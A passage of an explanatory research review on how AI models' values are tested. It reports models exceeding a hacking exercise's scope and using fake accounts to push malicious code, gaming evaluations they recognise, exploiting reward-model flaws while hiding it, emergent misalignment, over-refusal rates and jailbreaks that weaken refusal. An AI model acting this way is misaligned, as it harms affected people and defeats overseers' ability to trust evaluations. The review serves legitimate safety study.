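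The two findings are compatible because OpenAI used fictional scenarios rather than explanations of a spec, and its later training contained nothing about safety that could have reinforced them. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) followed the method of Li and colleagues with Gemini 3 Flash in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, and found that fine-tuning on conversations instilled traits that carried over to unfamiliar situations.

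### Following the charter or the money

Baines and colleagues designed a more controlled test in an invented world, where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. A charter sets the rules for which crew should go, based on criteria such as skill and how many voyages each crew has already had that year, but not price. The rival motive is to hire the cheapest crew. Under the charter, there is exactly one right choice whenever any crew qualifies, so the researchers could mark every choice without agreeing on what is morally right.

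They midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter or dispatchers who maximise profit. All copies then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter's crew was also the cheapest. In a second version, 2% of the examples (164) showed the dispatcher acting on the opposite motive to the one in the documents. The table shows how often each copy followed the motive it had read about when the two led to different crews:

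| Documents about | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The first column is strong evidence that documents can decide what a model learns from ambiguous examples. The second shows how easily clear examples can undo this. The levels with randomly placed coins that did so much to correct the coin-seeking agent also made up two percent of the total. In both cases, the two goals led to different actions only in these examples, so no other examples gave evidence about which goal to learn. It is reasonable for a learner to give weight to such evidence, but a developer who can't find every misleading example in a large dataset has reason to worry.

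Explanations may still limit the harm from contradictory examples. When Baines and colleagues repeated the email-agent experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with 2% of the examples contradicting the spec, harmful behaviour rose from 6% to 31%. It was 65% without midtraining.

Raising the price of the charter's crew tested how much more the model would spend to follow the charter. The copy trained on ambiguous examples kept choosing this crew about as often as before. After training on the 2% of profit-seeking examples, the charter-trained copy chose it less often as the price rose. Its choices reflected a trade-off between the charter and the price, much as other models' answers reflected a trade-off between the need for a car and the short walk to the car wash.

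Another test used task examples that all clearly favoured the charter, and measured compliance with rules that the documents described but the task examples never required. Midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gain shrank when general descriptions replaced the documents that worked through cases under these rules. Some of the apparent learning from principles was therefore learning from examples inside the documents.

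The training method also mattered. In a Gemma 4 model, charter documents raised the share of choices that followed the charter by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same task. When the model could reason in writing, it often used the charter's criteria to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting the documents word for word, and then hired the cheapest one anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

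The two charter-trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air are the clearest case of knowledge without motivation. One followed the charter in 90% of conflicts and the other in 13%. Questions alone would not have revealed this difference, because in conversation their answers showed about equal knowledge of the charter's clauses and were about equally likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit.

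## Changing the wording or setting while the moral facts stay the same

A language model is trained on a great deal of moral advice, so it may reproduce the right answer to a moral question without the reasoning that justifies it. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate (UAB Reporter, a university news site, 2026).

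Good answers to well-known dilemmas are weak evidence of competence, because models were probably trained on both the dilemmas and the commentary on them. Haas and colleagues therefore propose adversarial tests, with new cases designed to draw wrong answers from a model that only predicts what people want to hear. In one of their examples, artificial insemination makes a father the half-brother of his own child, as would happen if the man's father donated the sperm. The case resembles incest, but nobody has sex with a relative, and the child's biological parents need not be related. A model that condemns it as incest is probably responding to the resemblance. Someone could still object for other reasons, so examiners have to check the model's reasons as well as its verdict.

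Other tests could confirm competence by changing one detail of a case at a time. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. A model that labels every lie wrong passes the weekday test but fails the party test, while a model whose verdict changes whenever the text changes fails only the weekday test. Either test alone can therefore be misleading, as with the two scores for the walker and the taxi models.

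### Edits that should not change the verdict

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then blamed the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or gave no verdict. For a smaller set of posts, the researchers also changed the instructions to the models.

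| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| One sentence or trivial detail | 7.5% |
| An added remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| The point of view or style of narration | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| The model got the post with no instructions | 55.0% |

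The models also varied when the post was unchanged. In 8.3% of cases, three runs on the original post did not all give the same verdict, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute most of the effect of trivial edits to chance. They may slightly overstate the role of chance. Three runs are more likely to include a disagreement than a single new run is to differ from the usual verdict, and GPT-4.1 changed 7.3% of its verdicts after trivial edits although its three runs disagreed in only 3.9% of cases.

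Edits to the posts changed 12.4% of verdicts. Some changes, such as from "the other party is at fault" to "no one is at fault", left the narrator innocent either way. But 58% of the changes, or about 7% of all verdicts, reversed whether the narrator was to blame. Changes were much more common in close cases. Verdicts of "no one at fault" changed 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% for "other party at fault".

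In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When his closing question became "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him. This remark doesn't change what he did, but it could be evidence about his attitude. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that such remarks may carry relevant information. The changes in instructions are better evidence of a problem because they add nothing to the story.

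Four models that reason at length in writing still changed 19.4% of their verdicts. When the models rechecked their conclusions under all three sets of instructions, their verdicts agreed across the three 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never rechecked. This is probably because models recheck more often on harder cases, not because rechecking makes verdicts less stable.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites studies in which people's moral judgments also shifted with the order and wording of the scenarios, and says it is unsettled whether these effects are larger in language models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not give the rewritten posts to people, so there is no human figure to compare with the 24.3%.

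### Steadier without being more independent

A model can become more consistent without judging any better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model with rewards for its own moral arguments, then reversed the order of the options in difficult dilemmas. It also had each party to a conflict tell the story in turn, and measured how often the model sided with whoever was telling it.

| | Verdict changes with option order | Sides with both narrators |
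|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.3% | 45.3% |
| After training | 6.6% | 44.0% |
| Untrained, with four selected examples in the prompt | 2.1% | 26.8% |
| Untrained, with random examples in the prompt | 4.3% | 48.8% |

Almost any examples made the model less sensitive to the order of the options, but only examples chosen for the purpose made it less likely to agree with both sides. A researcher who tested only for sensitivity to order would have concluded that all three methods worked.

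The format can also make models look worse than they are. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar discusses MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral cases for which philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria. The best models scored only about 60–70%, but they had not received the same instructions as the philosophers. When Lazar and a colleague asked models to write the criteria instead, the models' criteria scored as high as 89% against the philosophers'.

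### Changes that should alter the answer

Harmful requests often contain alarming words, so a model trained to refuse them may learn to react to the words themselves. It might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. To test for this, researchers can replace "kill" with "close" and see whether the model now helps. They also need to test requests that are harmful in either wording, since a model that never refuses anything would pass the first test.

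Lazar's group applied a similar design to a different cue, a user's wish to get round a rule. In some cases, the rule was unjust, illegitimate or absurd, and helping the user would harm no one. In control cases, the model had good reason to refuse. GPT models refused both kinds of request at nearly the same high rate, while Grok was willing to help with the harmless requests and many of the harmful ones. Neither the GPT models' refusals nor Grok's depended much on whether the rule deserved to be followed. Claude and Gemini distinguished between the cases noticeably better.

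Lazar attributes the indiscriminate refusals to how developers train the models, not to a lack of ability. That is plausible, but refusal rates alone can't show which explanation is right. A model may detect that a rule is absurd and still refuse because its training strongly favoured obeying rules.

Another of the group's experiments varied how much was at stake. The researchers wrote "ladders" of seven statements, each with more of the same good thing than the last. A made-up example would run from saving one life to saving a thousand. Models put the steps in the expected order with about 97% accuracy. The researchers then had models choose between each step and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. If saving more lives is better, a model should not choose that option less often as the number of lives rises.

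GLM 4.5 Base, which has not been trained to act as an assistant, scored 10% for coherence, while the best models scored 70–80%. Some of the remaining inconsistency may be sampling error. If a model's true rates of choosing two neighbouring steps are 50% and 55%, 20 comparisons of each will put them in the wrong order about a third of the time. Lazar also noticed that models were more coherent on topics close to their alignment training. This would be a reason to doubt that their values carry over to unfamiliar situations, but the group has not yet tested that explanation.

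Researchers have to decide which changes should affect a model's moral judgments. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tests models with changes that alter people's judgments, such as how directly someone acts or how close they are to the person affected. A model that responds as people do has learned something about human moral judgment. But human judgments are an imperfect guide to which changes should matter, because people also respond to the order of the questions, which few people consider morally relevant.

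### Finding the morally relevant facts

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers and found that the vast majority tested models on scenarios that already highlight the morally relevant features. Real situations also contain many details that don't matter.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared the two kinds of case. Six language models and a group of people analysed 12 published scenarios, then 12 new ones with less loaded language and relevant facts embedded among irrelevant ones. About 590 other people in each experiment compared pairs of answers, choosing for example the one that better identified the morally important features. From these choices, the researchers calculated a score β for each system, with the human answers set to zero. The scores imply the following chance that an assessor prefers a model's answer to the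 human one:

P(model preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, although Claude's answer was still preferred about four times in ten even where the difference was largest. The human answers were also better than typical ones, because the researchers selected the best of several for each scenario. On the new scenarios, models still did about as well as people at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion.

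The irrelevant details might explain the decline, but so might the new scenarios' more neutral wording or the fact that they could not have appeared in training data. The experiments don't separate these causes. Answers from professional philosophers did no better than those from other people, so the assessors may not have been very good at recognising careful moral analysis.

A later study by Lazar's group avoids the main problem by adding distractions to the same cases. Models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 generated cases, then listed them again after the researchers added irrelevant details, a surrounding chat transcript or other diversions. The lists stayed largely the same. The distractions did confuse a model with only half a billion parameters, so the test can detect at least severe failures.

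This is better evidence about distraction than the earlier study provides, and it suggests that recent models can ignore irrelevant details in short texts. But it measures whether the lists stay the same, so a model that misses the same fact both times would also do well. Lazar adds that someone who has reduced a real situation to a few hundred words has already made most of the decisions about what matters.

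### What models say they would do

All these tests concern verdicts or requests for help. The easiest way to find out what a model would do itself is to ask it, but researchers disagree about how reliable its answer is. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) cites four studies that found persistent gaps between what models say and what they do, and five in which stated values or preferences predicted behaviour in particular settings. Even an accurate prediction may not come from self-knowledge, because a model could know how AI assistants usually behave and assume it behaves the same way.

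To separate the two, Blandfort and Pawar tested 12 model configurations on nine sets of behavioural tests, which covered things like lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and breaking company policy. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, separately for each exam subject. The model then estimated these rates. The researchers asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general" and calculated how closely each set of estimates followed the model's real behaviour:

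| Information in the question | Correlation when asked about itself | Correlation when asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

A model's description of itself therefore predicted its behaviour no better than its description of AI agents in general. Models given a record of their own past behaviour also had no advantage over another model given the same record. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their behaviour, compared with 0.28 for predictions by Claude Sonnet 4. The larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour than the smaller ones.

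The average of other models' answers about themselves also predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24). That comparison is uneven because averaging cancels some of the random errors in the answers. In a fairer comparison, a single model's answers fit its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fit other models' behaviour.

On some tests, a model could hardly have shown self-knowledge because the models all behaved alike. To estimate how much behaviour was individual, Blandfort and Pawar used:

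individual share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between one model's behaviour and the average of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement error allows. The share was about 4% for which exam subjects are hard for a model, but up to about 97% for how it behaves as an agent. The poor predictions about agents are therefore more informative, though the models were given only the start of each agent task and would have had to predict a long series of events.

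Asking the model about itself instead of AI agents in general had one reliable effect, which was to lower its estimates for harmful behaviour by 15 percentage points. Training a model on its own record improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour it was predicting.

The mismatch resembles Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken explanation of how it adds numbers. A model may learn to describe good conduct from text about AI assistants, while other parts of its training determine what it does. In that case, the values it professes are weak evidence of how it behaves, and so are its guesses about strangers' choices in the Deep Value Benchmark.

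### When the test itself is the cue

Observing a model's behaviour avoids relying on its own account, but tests have recognisable features, such as an invented company, a tidy problem or an unusually easy chance to do harm. If developers reward good behaviour in such settings, a model may learn to behave well in general, or only when a situation looks like a test. In the second case, the model would be relying on a surface correlate of the value, like the politeness that always accompanied honesty.

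Let a be the share of test cases that the model takes to be tests, t its rate of misbehaviour in those cases, and r its rate when it takes the situation to be real. The examiner observes:

misbehaviour in the test = a × t + (1 − a) × r

Suppose a model recognises 90% of the test cases as tests and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 1%, the same as for a model that misbehaves 1% of the time everywhere. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to keep the choice the same and vary only the signs of a test, or find out whether the model thinks the situation is real.

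In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a similar concern about the alignment benchmarks that companies report. It is hard to tell whether training has improved the models or just taught them to game the benchmarks.

A disagreement about a real case shows the difficulty. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses for its generally released models. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts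 to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains this. Both explanations predict good behaviour in the exercise, so observing it doesn't show which is right. Recognising a test could also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes an exercise is entirely simulated might do things it would avoid if it believed real people were involved.

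Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Its evidence includes experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the evaluation group METR assessed this part of the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods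 would detect a higher risk.

METR's review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though METR says Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change before publication. Examples found only in the internal version made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

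## What training effects and internal representations show about values

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task sometimes changes how it behaves in unrelated conversations. These side effects provide evidence about what the model learned that doesn't depend on the model's account of its values.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. The user doesn't ask for a flaw, and the assistant doesn't mention it. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recall in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

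The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original figures as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the fairer estimate, because the researchers chose the eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour.

### The same code for a security class

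Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security class. The broad misalignment largely vanished. Safer coding does not explain the change, since *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the class requests write insecure code about as often as models trained on the original requests.

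Both models had therefore learned to write the same kind of flawed code, and if they had learned nothing else, they should have answered unrelated questions in the same way. But the two sets of examples imply different things about the assistant. An assistant that slips flaws into a stranger's program is careless or malicious, while one that gives them to a teacher is being helpful. The first model seems to have learned a more general disposition that would explain the flawed code and that also affects what it writes about history or medicine. Similarly, different stated reasons for the same cheese preferences could lead models to generalise differently.

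Later work found some misalignment in the control models, which were trained on the class requests. *Inoculation Prompting* reports that they give misaligned answers a small fraction of the time when a system prompt says "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", while the original model gives none. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-4.1. The stated purpose may have made the misalignment depend on a particular setting instead of preventing it.

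Mixing good examples into harmful training data can also leave misalignment that the usual test questions miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer in a Python template, the rate rose to 25%. With the same template, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

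The fish model's bad behaviour extended well beyond recipes, but it depended on a surface cue. A disposition can thus affect many kinds of behaviour even if it appears only in narrow circumstances.

### Features that control the effect

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and each set of bad advice had this effect, while correct advice did not. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

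The researchers used a second network, which breaks activations into 2.1 million features, to find out what fine-tuning had changed inside the model. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, added each one to the original model's activations, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. The strongest is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

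They propose that during pretraining the model learns to imitate the many kinds of characters in its training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers then strengthens a character who gives bad advice, because this makes those answers more probable, and the model also takes on the character's other traits.

There is good evidence that this feature affects behaviour, since strengthening it increases misalignment and weakening it reduces misalignment, in models trained on different subjects. But it doesn't control every kind of bad behaviour. Strengthening it led models to recommend illegal acts more often without making their answers less accurate, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that training on bad advice also weakens a feature associated with the model's usual role as an assistant. Restoring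 that feature brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models.

Wang and colleagues also found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce misalignment in the insecure-code model to 0.1%. That figure may overstate the recovery, because Dubiński and colleagues report that models trained on 10,000 good examples could look aligned on ordinary questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the insecure-code training.

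### Removing a persona before it forms

Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before the harmful training. An untouched 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The words were identical, so the differences in activations came from who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf extracted a few directions that captured these differences and then intervened on them:

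| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same, with the persona directions removed throughout training | 0.0% |
| Same, with random directions removed throughout training | 27.5% |
| Never fine-tuned, with the persona directions added | up to 45.4% |

This is strong evidence that the directions can produce misalignment. The evidence that they link training on bad advice to broader misalignment is weaker, because removing them during training also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, leaving it nothing to generalise. Removing them after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

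The result also may not explain the original control. In Nadaf's fine-tuning runs, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the class requests.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced persona features for bad characters to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. The difference may be that the assistant itself gives the bad answer in these pairs, or it may be due to the format.

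### Other explanations

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation to similar cases. They measured how far 822 prompts were from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The farther a prompt was from the data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

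In three of the four datasets, nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room for a harmful answer. The insecure-code data did not have this confound. The reported correlation is from the best-fitting layer, so it may be somewhat inflated.

Another of their results is harder to reconcile with a single evil persona. They extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, whose misalignment rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment to 1.3%. These findings count against one universal direction, but a model could still have several personas that different contexts bring out.

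Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, attribute the broad misalignment that can follow training on insecure code to excessive training. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. On average, models had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by the last checkpoint at which their alignment was not detectably worse than that of models trained on secure code. Stopping early can therefore be a useful safeguard. The result also suggests that a model can learn to write insecure code without a broad change in disposition.

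However, a disposition may begin to form before it shows in behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when 5% of the training data was bad, even though the models still scored zero for misalignment. The timing also doesn't establish what the extra training changes.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) proposes that training models against their own beliefs can also induce misalignment. This would help explain why false answers with no obvious malice can have broad effects. It also fits the security class example, in which the user asks for flawed code, because the model can supply the code without presenting it as good. A useful comparison would train two models on the same false answers, with only one of the models knowing that they are false.

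### Exploiting flaws left out of training

A reward model is a network that scores another model's answers during training. In an audit published in 2025, Marks and colleagues taught a language model about supposed flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them and to hide what it was doing. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes 52 such flaws, all invented, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.

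Putting chocolate in recipes could be just a habit. On the flaws it had practised exploiting, a model with 40 separate habits of this kind would behave the same as one that had learned to produce whatever reward models score highly. The two would differ on flaws that the model had learned about but never practised exploiting. One of these held-out flaws is a supposed preference among reward models for Spanish answers that contain a colour word. A habit of adding chocolate to recipes wouldn't lead a model to mention colours in Spanish, but a general aim of getting high scores from reward models would.

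Marks and colleagues found that the model exploited flaws that had been held out of its training. This is much better evidence of a general objective than chocolate recipes are, however many the model writes. Similarly, if an Othello model plays well from openings missing from its training, that is evidence that it hasn't just memorised games.

A simpler possibility is that the model uses more colour words in Spanish only because it associates the two after reading that Spanish answers with colour words score well. To rule this out, researchers need to compare it with a copy that learned about the flaws but never practised exploiting any of them. If that copy exploits the held-out flaws much less than the model that practised, the practice must have taught something general.

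The model's output alone cannot show which explanation is correct. *Diff Mining* compares the word probabilities of a fine-tuned model with those of the original. On an open replication of the audited model, this method found colour words in Spanish text, which both explanations predict. The model's self-reports are even less useful. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the replication admitted to exploiting flaws 0% of the time in a baseline test.

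### Harmfulness and refusal

A model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb may represent the request as harmful, or it may only have learned which requests to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, examined harmful requests that a model mistakenly accepted and harmless requests that it mistakenly refused. At the end of the user's request, the activations for the accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests, but just before the reply they resembled those for accepted harmless requests. The activations for the refused harmless requests resembled those for other harmless requests at the first point and those for refused harmful requests at the second.

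The researchers extracted one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Adding either could make a model refuse a harmless request, so they could not tell from refusals whether the directions had different meanings. They therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No", a word associated with refusal, if not.

| Request | Usual answer | After changing harmfulness | After adding refusal |
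|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction changed the judgment about the cake, and subtracting it changed the judgment about the bomb. Adding the refusal direction favoured "No" whatever the request was, as we would expect if that direction promotes words of refusal rather than a judgment of harm.

This is good evidence that the models represent harmfulness separately from refusal and that this representation can affect their answers. A blog post about the study adds that some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, weaken the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal in place. The model can then comply with a request that it still represents as harmful.

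Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested how general the representation is. They first confirmed the separation between harm and refusal on 15 models, using requests that one model refused and another answered. A signal about harm alone should not depend on which model refused. On a scale where 0 means no link to a model's own decision, the signal at the end of the request scored 0.04 and the one just before the reply scored 0.23. For comparison, the model's probability of opening with a refusal scored 0.45.

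They then reworded requests so that harmful ones sounded more innocent and harmless ones more alarming. The table compares methods trained on the same 2,000 examples of each kind. The first score is the chance that a method ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.50. The second is the share of harmful requests the method catches when it raises as many false alarms as the models' own refusals do.

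| Method | Ranks harmful request higher | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, the detector from the original study | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Classifier that only counts words | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Classifier using a separate text-embedding model | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Linear probe at the end of the request | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| The models' own refusals | – | 32.1% |

Latent Guard caught 44% when it read the activations just before the reply, but at that point it mostly detects that the model is about to refuse. For example, Gemma-3-12B refused a harmless request for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay, and this version of Latent Guard flagged the request too.

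The signal at the end of the request is therefore real and mostly independent of refusal, but much of it could come from the wording. One result suggests that wording doesn't explain all of it. On harmful requests with a persuasive justification, the linear probe beat the text-embedding classifier in all 15 models.

### When the probe learns the shortcut

Probes can rely on wording even when they appear almost perfect. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests and found over 98% accuracy on held-out examples from the same datasets, but accuracy often fell sharply on new datasets. One probe for Llama-3.1-8B detected only 29% of the harmful requests in a new set, and one for Gemma-3-27B detected none.

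To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers kept the form of harmful requests but made their content harmless, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes still labelled 75–91% of these requests as harmful. When the researchers paraphrased the harmless requests from two of the datasets, the probes classified at least 96% correctly. Paraphrasing changed only the phrasing, so the original phrasing must have caused the false positives. Alarming words also caused false positives, for example in questions about how to kill a Python process.

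These results show what the probes learned, which isn't necessarily what the models represent. If most harmful examples are questions and most harmless ones are instructions, a probe can succeed by telling questions from instructions, even if the activations also contain a good representation of harm. The same ambiguity arises when a model is trained on answers that are always both honest and polite, since it could learn either trait. Random-label controls for probes would not remove this ambiguity, because the misleading cue is correlated with the correct label.

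Better training examples help a probe only with the cues they cover. Mishra and colleagues included harmless but harmful-sounding requests in the training data, and their probes became much better at ignoring alarming words. But at a threshold chosen for such requests, the linear probe flagged 59% of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, while the models refused only 4% of them.

### Predicting how one value affects others

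In October 2026, Liu and colleagues asked whether activations can predict the side effects of training a model on a single value. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained separate copies of four models on 49 of them, one value per copy. They tested every copy on scenarios in which two values conflict.

Let a be how strongly the original model follows some other value, from 0 to 1, and a′ how strongly the trained copy does. The effect of the training is:

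G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ is at least a

G = (a′ − a) / a if a′ is lower

If training on honesty raises a model's fairness score from 0.6 to 0.7, G is 0.25, because the training closed a quarter of the remaining gap. If the score drops to 0.45, G is −0.25.

To represent a value, the researchers gave the original model responses that support it and responses that oppose it, then took the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets. The more similar these differences were for two values, the more training on one tended to strengthen the other (rank correlation 0.45). The similarity of the values' written descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with this effect, so it was a poor guide to how training on one value would affect another.

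The prediction is useful but far from complete, since a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks. Some of the correlation may also come from shared style. For example, responses that support kindness and responses that support patience may both be warm in tone. A comparison based on the text of the example responses predicted better than one based on the descriptions but worse than one based on the activations, so wording probably explains only part of the result.

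The pattern is fairly general across models. The similarities between values had an average correlation of 0.84 across combinations of model and training method, and they helped predict both robustness and the effects of two kinds of fine-tuning. When the researchers trained models on 64 sets of six values, models trained on sets with more similar activations were better at returning to their values after they inserted a response that violated those values.

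Liu and colleagues chose the layer where adding a value's direction changed behaviour most, so these directions can influence what a model does. But they did not test whether training on one value changes another through the direction the two share. A more direct test would be to block that direction during training, as Nadaf did with the persona directions, and see whether the other value still changed. The result would be informative only if the model still learned the value it was being trained on.
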